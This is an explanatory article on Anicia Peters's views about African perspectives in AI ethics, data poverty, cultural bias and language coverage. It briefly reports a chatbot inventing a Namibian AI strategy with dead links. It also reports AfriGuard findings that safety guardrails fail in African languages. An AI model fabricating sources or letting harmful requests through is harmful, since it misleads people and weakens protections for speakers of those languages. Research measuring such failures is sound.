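# Anicia Peters on African perspectives in AI ethics and governance

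## Anicia Peters's work and the record of their views

Anicia Peters is a Namibian computer scientist who specialises in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them. They head Namibia's National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), the public body that coordinates the country's work on AI. In talks and interviews on AI ethics, Peters returns to the situation of a country that relies on AI systems designed, trained and owned by people elsewhere. The record of these views is thin for someone in so prominent a post, consisting of a few interviews, some short press reports and several co-written texts. Peters speaks sometimes as a researcher and sometimes for the Namibian state.

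### From interface design to science policy

Peters grew up in Rehoboth and Windhoek and took two undergraduate degrees at the Polytechnic of Namibia. They then went to Iowa State University for a master's degree and a doctorate in human-computer interaction, which they finished in 2014, according to Erin Malone's profile, *Anicia Peters*. They worked in Silicon Valley as a user-experience researcher at the software company Intuit and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Oregon State University, according to NUST's conference biography, *Prof. Anicia Peters*.

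HCI deals with programs that work as their makers intended but fail the people who have to use them, because the makers pictured users much like themselves. For example, a clinic's registration form that requires a street address works where every house has one. In a settlement without street names, the nurse can't get past the address field, even though the code has no bug. HCI researchers try to catch such mistakes early by finding out who will use the system, watching those people do the task, testing a rough version with them and changing whatever causes trouble. Someone with this training who encounters a chatbot or a diagnostic model will want to know whom its makers had in mind and on whom they tested it. They will also have questions about the training data, because the makers choose the data as well as the interface, and the data reflect the habits of whoever produced them.

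Peters linked HCI and AI fairly early, partly for tactical reasons. In a 2020 magazine article that Malone quotes, they reported that HCI graduates were ending up unemployed because few people recognised the subject. Peters's answer was to jump on the "bandwagon" of new technology and "integrate HCI with new emerging courses such as AI".

By then Peters had also initiated and co-chaired the first Africa Human Computer Interaction Conference (AfriCHI), held in Nairobi in November 2016, to bring forward the work of African technologists and researchers. The name echoes CHI, the main international conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), where Peters co-chaired the technical programme in 2023. With colleagues, they have written on "decolonising" HCI, which means reducing the influence of Western assumptions on how the field designs and studies technology. Peters is a critic of imported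 AI but has also received funding from Google, one of its largest makers. A speaker biography, the Namibia Oil and Gas Conference's *Anicia Peters*, lists a Google Inclusion Award in 2020 and a research grant from Google AI in 2021.

In 2015 Peters became dean of computing and informatics at the Namibia University of Science and Technology, the first Namibian to be a dean there, and in 2020 they became pro-vice-chancellor for research at the University of Namibia. In July 2021 President Hage Geingob made them chair of a task force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a common label for the spread of AI, robotics and connected devices through the economy. Peters chaired it until 2022. The task force assessed how ready Namibia was for these technologies, and Peters later said in AfricaLive's *The Path To Namibia’s Innovation-Led Future* that AI "emerged as a crucial enabler across all sectors".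 Its final report recommended a national AI institute, according to Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026) in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* that NCRST opened one on 23 September 2026.

*Prof Anicia Peters appointed NCRST CEO* (2022), in the business daily The Brief, reported the move to NCRST on 16 December, and Peters took office the following March. A 2004 act tasks the commission with coordinating, promoting and supervising research in Namibia. It awards grants, regulates biotechnology and runs the AI working group that is preparing a national AI strategy. Peters told AfricaLive that it "wears multiple hats", including those of regulator, policy adviser and coordinator of innovation. This breadth matters when weighing Peters's policy views, because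 when they call for local training or new rules, they are recommending work that their own commission would pay for or oversee.

Peters's job comes with two international posts, both of which concern research funding in general, with AI as one subject among many. Peters sits on the governing board of the Global Research Council, an association of national research funders. The board has up to twelve members, who serve three-year terms, and two of the seats are for sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Global Research Council's *Governing Board*. Peters is also chair-elect, for 2027, of an alliance of African science funders, according to the Global Research Council's *Anicia Peters*. The alliance grows out of the Science Granting Councils Initiative, a partnership of public funding agencies. IDRC, a Canadian development-research agency that helps finance the initiative, describes the alliance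 as a coordination mechanism that the councils will lead. IDRC, Norway, Britain and the health charity Wellcome will fund the initiative's next phase with a new investment of 50 million Canadian dollars.

### The UNESCO standard and Namibia's assessment

When Peters speaks about AI ethics as an official, they use UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence as their standard. Erasmus Shalihaxwe notes in *AI readiness stalled by policy shortfall* that the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in 2021. Unlike a treaty, it does not bind governments, but they agree to work towards it through their own laws and institutions. Peters and colleagues summarise it as calling for AI systems that are transparent, accountable and inclusive, protect human rights, and take account of gender and diversity.

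A ministry cannot tell from such broad principles where to begin, so UNESCO also offers a Readiness Assessment Methodology. A national team uses it to assess the country's preparedness in five dimensions, which TechAfrica News (2025) lists as legal, technical, social, educational and economic. The team checks, for example, whether the country has a data protection law, whether universities teach AI, and whether electricity and internet connections reach rural areas. The resulting report lists the gaps and makes recommendations, and the government can then write its AI strategy to address those gaps.

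*Namibia assesses AI readiness*, by Rudolf Gaiseb, reports that Namibia's education ministry, UNESCO and NCRST carried out the assessment together and that Japan funded it. NCRST helped diagnose the problems and now leads much of the response. This is common in a small research system, but it makes the diagnosis partly a self-assessment. A more important limit for Peters's argument is that the method examines a country and not the AI products used there. A team can establish that Namibia has no AI law without testing a single imported system on a Namibian user. The assessment is therefore decent evidence for the gaps in law, skills, data and infrastructure that Peters complains of, but it provides no evidence on whether foreign models misjudge Namibians.

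Peters presented the report at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok, held from 24 to 27 June 2025, some weeks before the launch at home in August. Tonata Kadhila (2025), in *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness*, reported that they described Namibia's progress in aligning with UNESCO's guidelines and its commitment to transparency, inclusiveness, accountability and human rights. Namibia had some standing on the subject, having co-hosted a Southern African forum on AI with UNESCO in Windhoek in 2022. Kadhila quotes no words of Peters's, and the commitments are Namibia's, so the Bangkok presentation counts as a government position with Peters as its messenger. (Peters was in Bangkok again in 2026, for the annual meeting of the Global Research Council. There they signed an agreement on studying research funding with RoRI, an institute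 that does research on research. That was a separate event.)

### The statements, 2023 to 2026

Marcello Franz interviewed Peters about AI in an early radio appearance on 15 March 2023, recorded as iono.fm's *Dr. Anicia Peters on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The written record starts on 26 April 2023 with *African world of AI*, the abstract of a recorded talk by Makuochi Nkwo, Annastasia Shipepe, Peters and the Egyptian researcher Shaimaa Lazem. The presenters warn that the wholesale adoption of AI developed without African perspectives could worsen its harms to users and communities. They want start-ups to ask people in the communities concerned what they think of a product idea, match the answers to principles of responsible AI and adjust the design, rather than rely on outside frameworks. The abstract describes a planned study and reports no results. Nkwo led the project, so although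 Peters was willing to put their name to the abstract, its wording is poor evidence of how they would phrase these views.

The AfricaLive interview, an undated question-and-answer piece that was online by May 2024, quotes Peters at length. Much of it is about hydrogen, water and energy. On AI, Peters talks mostly about training unemployed young people and about what an AI institute should do. Peters also worries that Namibia lacks research for policy advice at a time when "'high risk AI' may be allowed into Africa". The same answer mentions the European Union's AI Act, which uses "high risk" for systems that must meet stricter requirements. Peters seems to fear that products which would face those requirements in Europe could reach African users without them. Peters still wants foreign partners, for their expertise as well as their money, and values an outsider who will play "devil's advocate".

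On 5 September 2024, Future Media News reported that Peters had spoken about AI at a green hydrogen summit. On 9 September they addressed the national summit on information and communication technology in Windhoek, according to the news agency NAMPA's report *AI has the potential to revolutionise various sectors* (2024). Republikein's *Africa's voice does not echo in AI*, published seven weeks later, gives the fullest account of the speech. In it Peters criticises Namibia's over-reliance on imported AI and lists "unintended consequences", including the exclusion of African value systems and Indigenous knowledge. One of the few direct quotations is "Human control must remain paramount". Nearly all the rest is the reporter's paraphrase, so the word "over-reliant" may not be Peters's own.

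*Namibia's AI progress hindered by skills shortage, infrastructure deficits, regulatory gaps*, published in The Brief on 13 September 2024, contains longer quotations, including "AI must be designed to fit our national and regional context." The date suggests they come from the same speech, but the article does not name the event.

Peters's most personal statement of their views is in *Can AI replace human intelligence?*, a newspaper interview by Iréne-Mari van der Walt dated 30 August 2025. Peters calls AI "like a mirror" of the people who make it, and explains their complaint about foreign systems by saying that "as a developer you embed your own culture and nuances unknowingly". They also describe an AI system that invented a Namibian national AI strategy. People were delighted with it, and somebody wrote it into a politician's speech before anyone followed the cited links and found that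 the links led nowhere. Peters names neither the system nor the politician, so the story is hard to check, but it is a concrete example of their concern about AI misinforming Namibians about Namibia.

Peters seems to have published only one substantial text on AI in 2026, the chapter for the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations. Its co-authors, Simeon Hamukoshi and Sebrinah Van Rooyen, both work at NCRST, and it is written in an institutional voice, with phrases such as "Namibia recognizes" and "Namibia therefore emphasizes". Peters and colleagues write about strategy, funding, skills and missing legislation. They still describe the AI institute as a proposal, so the text predates its opening in September. They do not mention the idea that developers embed their culture in AI. Speaking that year about a planned science centre in the Windhoek township of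 Katutura, Peters said that science should not be "confined to institutions or policy documents", according to allAfrica's *Katutura Science Centre a Catalyst for Change* (2026). The remark was about public access to science and did not mention AI.

Most of the argument thus depends on the claim about developers, which Peters makes in their own words largely in a single newspaper interview. No one statement contains the whole argument, but its steps fit together. The argument is that developers, most of them in Europe and the United States, build their own norms into AI without noticing, and that the African data that might correct this bias is scarce, a condition Peters calls data poverty. Countries such as Namibia then depend on imported AI that suits them badly and that they do little to shape. Peters's remedy is to gather local data, train local developers and write rules that leave critical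 decisions to people.

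## How developers' culture and gender assumptions enter AI systems

In the August 2025 interview with van der Walt, Peters briefly explains how foreign norms get into AI. Peters says AI is "like a mirror" because it learns from whatever people put online and from every prompt they type, so if a system stereotypes people, those stereotypes came from people. Developers also build in their own norms "unknowingly", Peters says, and "that is why most AI models are European- and US-centric". For this reason, Peters thinks even a model trained on Namibian data might miss cultural nuance.

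If that is right, Namibia cannot solve the problem just by collecting data, because it also matters who decides what the system does with the data.

*Challenges and paradoxes in decolonising HCI* (2021), which Peters co-wrote with Lazem, Giglitto and others, draws on earlier research to show that AI systems which personalise internet content assume each device has one private user. This is untrue for many women in the Global South. Suppose a mother, her son and a grandmother share a phone in a Namibian village. The system combines the mother's questions about a pregnancy, the son's football videos and the grandmother's church music into a single profile that describes none of them. Data from more shared phones would only produce more such profiles, because the system would still treat each device as one person. A developer who grew up with a shared phone would probably have questioned that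 assumption.

It also matters who tests the system. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, recall that an African person noticed a generative AI system producing pictures of baboons when prompted with African names but not with English ones.

The word "unknowingly" is open to dispute. Adamu and Nkwo (2023), in *AI in Africa. Preliminary Notes on Design and Adoption*, agree with Peters that particular human values shape AI systems, but they blame commercial interest more than habit. They commend a Google platform that predicts cassava disease in Tanzania and Microsoft's FarmBeats, which advises farmers, yet they suspect that these projects open new markets and may leave farmers with endless subscriptions and debt. A developer who embeds a norm by accident can correct it once a colleague points it out. But if the norm makes money for the company, hiring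 a Namibian developer will change little, because that developer will follow the same business plan.

### Facebook in Namibia and the United States

Peters cited no study for the claim in the interview, but had spent years on the related problem of how people in different cultures use the same software. Peters, Oren and Bidwell (2012), in *Namibian and American cultural orientations toward facebook*, compared Americans, Namibians and Namibians living abroad. They found differences in why people joined, how they regarded their connections, how they presented themselves and shared photos, how they communicated about death, religion and politics, and what they meant by privacy.

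They also gave all three groups a questionnaire that measures collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. Researchers usually class Namibia as highly collectivist and the United States as highly individualist, but the groups' scores did not differ statistically. The study was exploratory and could have missed a small difference. Still, the result makes it harder to explain the groups' different habits by calling one country collectivist and the other individualist.

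Three years later, a larger study by Peters, Winschiers-Theophilus and Mennecke (2015), *Cultural influences on Facebook practices*, used online surveys and focus groups with undergraduates in Namibia and the United States. At the time, over 80 per cent of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada. The American students were increasingly censoring themselves, while more of the Namibians, for whom family and community structures are important, continued to post openly. The Americans also held back what they wrote but took less trouble to update their privacy settings, which Peters and her colleagues call an expressive privacy paradox.

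A designer who had watched only the American students might conclude that people want help limiting what they share, and would be wrong about many of the Namibians. This supports the premise of Peters's argument, that norms differ enough to matter for design. It is not evidence that developers put their norms into products, because Peters and colleagues studied users. One of their findings even suggests a limit on developers' influence, since people adapted Facebook to their offline customs. How far people can do the same with AI depends on the product. A student can decide what to post and can reword a question to a chatbot, but someone whose loan application has been scored by a model has no comparable way to adapt the system to local custom.

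### A plan for start-ups

The 2023 talk *African world of AI* proposed addressing the problem at the design stage by having start-ups consult communities about their product ideas. Nkwo, Peters and the other presenters wanted to observe how designers interpret the opinions they collect and turn them into product changes, using principles of responsible AI.

Matching a community's opinions to responsible-AI guidelines is difficult because designers' own assumptions can determine the match. Suppose a start-up plans a chatbot for clinic patients, and people in a village tell its designers that an aunt or an elder normally takes part in decisions about treatment. One designer might treat this as a privacy issue and deny the relatives access, while another might treat it as a matter of inclusion and let them in. Both have consulted the community and can cite a principle, but each has decided according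 to their own view of the family. The presenters objected to frameworks that don't align with communities' values, yet they planned to map opinions onto responsible-AI guidelines and feed the results back into existing frameworks. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Elish, Gabriel, Mohamed and colleagues had already warned more broadly of a lack of clarity about what meaningful participation in AI involves and what people expect it to achieve.

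The project's proposal is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the project appears not to have published results from the start-ups. IRCAI, a UNESCO-backed research centre, included the project in its 2022 collection *Responsible Human-centered AI in Africa (RHAI-AFRICA)*. The entry describes a collaboration between the University of Namibia and an Egyptian research institute to produce short courses, an educational platform and teaching materials in local languages. The team planned to develop the curriculum first and listed funding among its needs. Nkwo's 2023 article with Adamu recommends a similar procedure, in which designers learn a community's values and social rules and translate them into design requirements, but it is a debate piece that draws on other people's research.

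### GenderMag and the position of women

Better evidence that developers embed assumptions without noticing comes from research on gender. Peters helped to develop GenderMag, a method for finding software features that suit the habits of one gender better than those of another. Burnett, Stumpf and colleagues, Peters among them, set it out in *GenderMag* (2016). It uses five facets, which are ways in which people differ when they work with software and in which earlier research had found differences between men and women on average:

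- why they use technology, for its own sake or to get a task done
- whether they gather a lot of information before acting or follow the first promising lead
- how confident they are with computers
- how willing they are to take risks with an unfamiliar feature
- whether they learn by tinkering or prefer a step-by-step process

Evaluators work with personas, invented users who each have a fixed set of these traits. Abby uses technology to finish tasks, reads thoroughly, has little confidence with computers, avoids risk and prefers instructions. Tim likes technology for its own sake and learns by trying things out. Pat falls between them. The team chooses a persona and goes through a task, asking at each step whether this user would have the step in mind as a goal, would know what to do, and would be able to tell that it had worked. If any answer is no or maybe, the team writes down the trait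 responsible.

An AI writing assistant might appear in a word processor as a small star without a label. Abby is finishing a letter to her child's school and wants it to sound more polite. She may well want help with the wording, but she doesn't know that the star offers it and can't be sure that clicking won't overwrite her letter, so she leaves it alone. The team records one problem under risk and another under learning style. Tim would have clicked the star to see what happened. A label, a preview and a visible undo button would help Abby without hindering Tim.

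Burnett, Peters and colleagues tested the method on real products in *Finding Gender-Inclusiveness Software Issues with GenderMag* (2016), a field study with software teams at three large American technology organisations. The teams found gender-inclusiveness problems in 25 per cent of the features they evaluated. They were inspecting software they built or maintained themselves, and nobody had set out to exclude women, so the problems appear to have been introduced unknowingly. However, a walkthrough with a persona only predicts problems, and real users would be needed to confirm them.

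Researchers have since applied the facets to AI. Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles*, ran 18 experiments and discarded two. Each compared two versions of an AI product, one that followed a design guideline and one that broke it. The version that followed the guideline nearly always served a wider range of users, though which users gained most depended on the guideline. Participants' problem-solving styles also differed by gender and age.

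These studies support Peters's argument by showing that developers' habits get into products, but they complicate it by showing that the same developers can find many of the faults if they follow a procedure that makes them imagine somebody else. A version of GenderMag for culture might do some of the work that Peters would give to local developers. Its facets would need to be based on research in Namibia, and the Facebook studies are a small beginning at most.

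Peters has also tried to change who designs technology. They started the Namibia Women in Computing conference, researched the position of women in politics and decision-making in southern Africa and, in 2019, received a UNESCO research chair in gender and digital technologies, according to Malone's profile. NCRST has run a National Innovation Challenge for Women since 2017. Peters told AfricaLive that by 2022 it had reached over 1,256 women and trained 128 of them, in fields from energy and agriculture to cosmetics, and that shops stock some of their products. Peters gives no figure for how many of the women's businesses lasted. NCRST later opened the challenge to men because, Peters said, boys are the ones falling behind in some areas. This is consistent with GenderMag, which is used to find anyone a design leaves out, whether or not they are women.

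Peters's 2026 chapter with Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen calls for women to take part in all decisions about AI. The technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi doubts that Namibia will adopt explicit gender provisions. If the centre is right, women's participation will depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the institutions. Peters's record suggests that goodwill can achieve something, but a successor at NCRST would not have to show the same goodwill.

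### Whose African values?

Peters says that imported AI leaves out African value systems, which raises the question of whether Africans share one set of values that a developer could put in. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Amugongo and colleagues, who surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries between July and October 2023. The respondents worked with AI, studied it or took a professional interest in it. Most had links with workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana, and 90 per cent had a degree.

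The respondents overwhelmingly agreed that "We must always consider our families, neighbours and colleagues". Most also said that the community they grew up in guides their values, and this did not vary significantly between countries. On the whole, they said African traditions or religion influenced them more than the technologies they use. If people who build AI bring their home community's values to work, it is at least plausible that those in California do so too.

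Countries were divided over the opposite sentiment, that people may do what they like with their lives and should ignore their community's judgement. In Namibia 55 per cent agreed and in South Africa 53 per cent, while 83 per cent of Zambians, 60 per cent of Ethiopians and 52 per cent of Nigerians disagreed. The difference between countries was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but this is modest evidence from a questionnaire with 36 questions. Some of the ten countries compared had only about five respondents, so chance may have affected the percentages considerably. Even so, many Namibians apparently saw no conflict between caring for their neighbours and ignoring their judgement. A developer who gave a chatbot a single set of "African communal values" could easily misrepresent Namibians' views.

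Where people currently live also seems to matter. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 trusted AI used by a local doctor or a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 who had moved to another continent. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that those abroad may know more about racial discrimination in medicine, or that "local doctor" makes people think of someone with ties to the community. They recognise that an English questionnaire, sent mainly to people connected with two events, can't represent the continent.

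In *No More Solutionism or Saviourism in Futuring African HCI*, Adamu (2022) treats a unified "Africa" as an idea invented first by the colonial powers and then by the nationalists and pan-Africanists who opposed them. The paper opens with a keynote in which Peters asked how researchers might reinvent African identities of innovation. Adamu responds with a "manyfesto", a view of the world that leaves room for many others. If Adamu is right, "African perspectives" can only mean many local perspectives.

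Peters has co-written criticism of the idea that local developers are the solution. For one paper, she, Lazem and colleagues surveyed organisers of AfriCHI and its Arab counterpart, ArabHCI. They received 20 replies, 17 of them from AfriCHI, and 12 of those 17 people replied only after a personal message from someone they knew. The paper describes three paradoxes, based on the replies, the literature and the researchers' own experience.

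The terminology paradox concerns the word "decolonisation", which reached local researchers largely through Western debates and may offend Western colleagues whose support they need. Some respondents were more willing to act when the survey asked about an "emphasis on local knowledge", although this phrase was intended to mean roughly the same thing as "decolonisation". The ethical paradox is that researchers often pursue independence from Western ideas with Western money and under Western reviewers. In a project to preserve the songs and oral traditions of Egyptian Bedouins, local designers were supposed to lead, but they thought the funders and academics had the most power and gained the most.

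The micro-colonisation paradox is the strongest objection to a simple version of Peters's argument, because local researchers can also impose on communities in their own country. Earlier work found local designers who lacked empathy with a culturally distant community, disregarded its customs and treated its members as alien. One respondent saw no need for a local perspective, explaining, "I am doing research on AI which is the same everywhere". Lazem and colleagues define "Western" as a system of knowledge that people can adopt anywhere. By that definition, a developer in Windhoek who learned from American textbooks may embed much the same norms as one in Seattle, and just as unknowingly. A team with a Namibian developer is more likely to notice a mistake about Namibians, but it may still miss mistakes about the ovaHimba or the San.

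Africans also do not yet write most of the research that could guide such a developer. In *Who Speaks for African HCI?*, Elmimouni, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) examined 268 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and found that 65 per cent of author contributions came from institutions outside Africa. They counted by institution, so work by an African researcher employed in Europe counts as coming from outside Africa. Namibia is among the four countries that account for most of the African share.

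### Co-design with ovaHimba and San communities

A group at the Namibia University of Science and Technology (NUST) is trying to address this problem by involving the people concerned in the design work. Indongo presented the group's efforts to co-design AI systems with ovaHimba and San communities at a Paris symposium in February 2025, NUST reports, and a paper on the work followed in 2026. Co-design involves a community earlier than the start-up plan does, because the community helps decide what to make instead of giving opinions on an existing product idea. *In Search of Alternatives* (MuAshekele, Kandjengo et al., 2025), for instance, describes a digital innovation game developed with a San community in the hope of encouraging the community's own inventions. Heike Winschiers-Theophilus, who co-wrote the paper, had worked with Peters on the 2015 Facebook study.

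NUST's *Automating Ethical Engagement Protocols For the Ovahimba Indigenous Community* describes plans for an AI system that would guide researchers in dealing respectfully with the ovaHimba, a semi-nomadic people of northern Namibia and southern Angola. Its rules would draw on the OCAP principles, under which a community owns and controls data about itself, and on ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of mutual dependence. The aim is to protect the community's autonomy, but OCAP comes from Indigenous peoples in Canada, and someone still has to decide how OCAP and ubuntu apply in an ovaHimba village. If the developers decide that alone, they will build their own assumptions into a system meant to keep such assumptions out.

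Co-design lowers this risk because community members can object while the design is still easy to change. But it is slow, and its results are specific to the community involved. The ovaHimba and the San have different languages and histories, so a team can infer little from one community's approval about what the other would accept.

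## Missing African data and languages, and who controls the data

Peters uses "data poverty" to mean that Africa has too little data for training AI models. According to van der Walt, Peters warned at the 2024 ICT summit that Africans may not benefit from AI because developers do not train models on African data. In Republikein's paraphrase of the speech, Peters also feared that AI might leave out African languages and Indigenous knowledge, meaning what a community knows and passes down, such as the uses of medicinal plants.

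Suppose a farmer in Ohangwena, in the far north of Namibia, asks a chatbot in Oshikwanyama why her goats are losing weight. Few people have written in Oshikwanyama about goats, and little of that writing is online, partly because more than a third of Namibians do not use the internet, according to figures that Peters and colleagues cite. The web text used to train the chatbot therefore contains few sentences in her language and few facts about grazing in Ohangwena. The chatbot may reply in broken Oshikwanyama, switch to English or recommend a feed that no shop nearby sells, so she would gain little from a product that works well for a farmer in Iowa.

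Data poverty probably does most harm to Namibians who are comfortable only in a local language, since an official in Windhoek can question a model in English. Missing language and missing facts are also separate problems, because a model could write perfect Oshikwanyama and still lack any information about local grazing.

Peters's own evidence is about facts missing from AI answers. They told van der Walt that they know the Namibian researchers in their field and notice when an AI system's answer omits those researchers' work. As head of the national research commission, Peters is well placed to notice this, but they do not name the system or say how often it happens. The cause is also unclear. The papers may never have been online, or they may have appeared too rarely in the model's training data for it to recall them. A chatbot that searches the web may also have found better-known foreign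 papers first, in which case a Namibian repository would help only if search engines ranked it highly. NCRST could investigate this fairly cheaply. It has registered more than 70 research institutions, so it could ask several chatbots about those institutions' subjects and check whether the answers omit Namibian papers more often than equally cited foreign ones.

### Why little text makes a language hard to learn

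A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting when it is wrong, so it can learn little about a word that appears in only four sentences. This is a particular problem for Oshiwambo, the group of Bantu dialects, including Oshikwanyama and Oshindonga, that about half of Namibian households speak at home. An Oshiwambo verb changes its form to show who is acting, on what and when, so it has far more forms than an English verb and each form is rarer. Before training, a program called a tokeniser also cuts the text into pieces. A tokeniser built mostly from English tends to cut Oshiwambo words into short fragments that mean little by themselves.

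In *African languages for AI*, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025) blame the shortage of text in African languages on decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government. They add that datasets are more expensive to build because many African languages lack keyboards, spell-checkers and a uniform spelling.

The subject of the training text also matters. Quartz's *The poetic process powering machine translation in Namibia* describes how the Namibian data scientist Onyothi Nekoto collected stories, songs and recipes in Khoekhoegowab from a speaker of the language. Nekoto could have had American news translated instead, but a model trained on it would do worse when two Namibians used it to discuss business.

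### How well current models handle African languages

Africans speak over 2,000 languages, yet *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5 per cent of FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text. Russian makes up 13.3 per cent. The report also found that, across 14 African languages, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tended to perform better in those with more text in FineWeb2. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This supports Peters's claim that missing data leads to weaker AI, although 14 languages is a small sample.

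The newest models have closed much of the gap between English and the largest African languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2 per cent of its English score in Swahili and 98.5 per cent in Yoruba on translated exam questions. About a year earlier, Anthropic's best result in Yoruba was 78.9 per cent, though on a different translation of the test. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0 per cent in Yoruba, and a Namibian start-up may not be able to afford the largest model.

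Exam questions test whether a model can read Yoruba, but reveal little about how well it writes Yoruba or what it knows about Nigeria. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models translate a text through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on languages with plenty of data, but scored 75.4 when the series consisted of African and South American languages with little data. The next-best model scored 43.7 on that series. Companies have released stronger models since the paper appeared in April.

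Safety measures also work less well in African languages. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in ten of these languages. Nearly half of the guardrail models, which screen what users type, scored 53.1 per cent or less, when random guessing would score about 50. Chatbots often failed to refuse harmful requests, and their answers gave no real help only because the language was so poor.

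Oshiwambo is not among the ten languages. The team produced the African versions with Google Translate, which doesn't offer Oshiwambo, and native speakers then corrected them. A language with little data is therefore also harder to test.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) reports that DeepL and Microsoft Translator don't support Oshiwambo either. Leading chatbots produce text that looks like Oshiwambo, but Küpers knew of no published test of its quality and is preparing one. It will have 600 English items, which two Namibian translators are translating into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. About 30 per cent of the items paraphrase questions that people sent to a Namibian WhatsApp assistant. The first scores are due at the end of 2026. In a few informal trials, Küpers's team thought that Meta's Muse Spark wrote noticeably better Oshiwambo than its rivals, although Meta has not said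 that it trained the model on the language.

Speech recognition is further behind. Proto says on its product page, *Oshiwambo*, that its system has a word error rate of about 30 per cent, against a target of 10 per cent. Proto also says that the Bank of Namibia and the communications regulator already use its Oshiwambo voice system to take consumer complaints.

If foreign companies' models keep improving at this rate, they may well produce good Oshiwambo before Namibia has built its own model. That would solve much of the language problem but leave Namibia just as dependent on imported AI. The models would still lack facts that exist only on paper in Namibia, and Peters's remedy would help most with those.

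### From the drawer to the developer

Peters told van der Walt that data is often "lying in someone's drawer", so Namibians have to keep looking for it. Unemployed young people could learn to "curate and clean" it, and it would then go into a repository with whatever data Namibia can collect online. After that, Peters said, "we can build our own developer base". Peters acknowledges that this would take significant investment. In their 2026 chapter, Peters and colleagues list high-quality datasets among the country's next steps, and health and agriculture among its priorities for AI.

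Suppose NCRST wants a model that warns farmers in Ohangwena about outbreaks of livestock disease, and a retired animal-health officer has 20 years of notebooks in a drawer. Someone first has to find out that the notebooks exist and whether they belong to the officer or the ministry. The notebooks may also be unrepresentative. If the officer mostly visited villages near the road, remote villages will seem to have had no disease.

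A trainee then photographs the pages and types them up, but interpreting them is harder. The officer may have used one local name for two diseases that vets treat differently, and a blank line could mean that no animals were sick or that nobody visited. The trainee needs help from a vet and perhaps from the officer, who may not remember.

Cleaning also reduces the amount of data. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) reports that a team in Mali recorded 612 hours of Bambara speech and ended up with about 423 hours of usable segments. That team made its recordings for the purpose, so old notebooks could easily yield less. To simplify training, it also concentrated on southern Mali, so its data doesn't represent all the country's accents.

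The typed notebooks in the repository need consistent dates, place names and disease codes, and rules about who may read them. Deleting the farmers' names may not be enough to keep them anonymous, because neighbours would recognise the only large herd in a village. Somebody also has to pay for storage and updates after the first grant runs out.

Developers can then train the model on the older notebooks and check whether it would have predicted the outbreaks in the newer ones. They should also compare it with a simple rule, such as warning farmers after heavy rain, because a model that does no better isn't worth maintaining. Computing power may not be the main obstacle, since Peters told The Brief in 2024 that two Namibian universities had underused high-performance computing centres. But the model will get worse as rainfall and herds change, unless officers keep sending in new records. The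 plan therefore needs money every year, and Peters has given no estimate of the cost.

### Indigenous knowledge and benefit-sharing

The notebooks might also mention that a farmer treats her goats with a certain root. If a drug company read this in the repository, it could develop a product and owe her nothing. Peters discussed this danger with AfricaLive. They wanted to "build repositories of that indigenous knowledge" and to prevent exploitation by sharing benefits with communities, so that whoever profits from the knowledge gives part of the gain to the people it came from, for example as money or jobs. NCRST was then validating a national policy on Indigenous knowledge and appointing a council for it. Peters also said that research projects fail if communities do not take part and benefit.

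Statements in the AfricaLive and van der Walt interviews, the 2026 chapter and the two newspaper reports from 2024 suggest that Peters thinks Namibians should hold the data, build products with it and pay the communities it came from. In these sources, Peters does not use the phrase "data sovereignty", which means a country's or community's control over how others collect, store, use and profit from data about it.

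In these statements, Peters does not say who decides when the state and a community disagree. She lists "data manager" among NCRST's roles, so NCRST might well run the repository. A San community that wanted its plant knowledge removed would then have to ask a state body, and Peters does not say whether it could refuse.

AI also makes benefits harder to share. A company that sells a medicine made from one root can identify the plant and perhaps the community whose knowledge it used. But if a model learns from thousands of notebooks, nobody can reliably tell how much one farmer's remedy contributed to its answers. Communities would therefore need to agree on payment before training starts, which may be complicated by neighbouring communities knowing the same remedy.

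### Consent and the Data Protection Bill

Peters also told van der Walt that Namibia could "scrape all the data we can find on Namibia". Scraping means using a program to copy web pages in bulk, usually without asking the people who wrote them. This is hard to reconcile with Peters's concern about exploitation. A Namibian repository would keep more of the profit in the country, but a woman whose posts about her illness were scraped into it would still not have consented. NCRST could scrape government reports and ask permission for personal or communal material, but Peters does not make this distinction.

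Asking people for their data is possible but slower. According to WiMLDS's *Digital Museum*, Nekoto has been working with war veterans and holders of Indigenous knowledge to collect a million sentences in Namibian languages, and the project was seeking donations.

A data protection law could limit scraping, but Namibia's Data Protection Bill appears not to have become law by November 2026. Adams & Adams' *More on the Draft Data Protection Bill* reports that critics of the 2022 draft thought its consent rules were underdeveloped. In August 2025 the information minister, Emma Theofelus, said the bill would go to parliament that September, according to NAMPA's *Data Protection Bill to be tabled in September* (2025). Frederico Links, a Namibian researcher, told Windhoek Express that the bill still did too little for the people whose data others hold. As far as Links knew, the drafters had removed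 a section on those people's rights in 2020 and had not substantially restored it.

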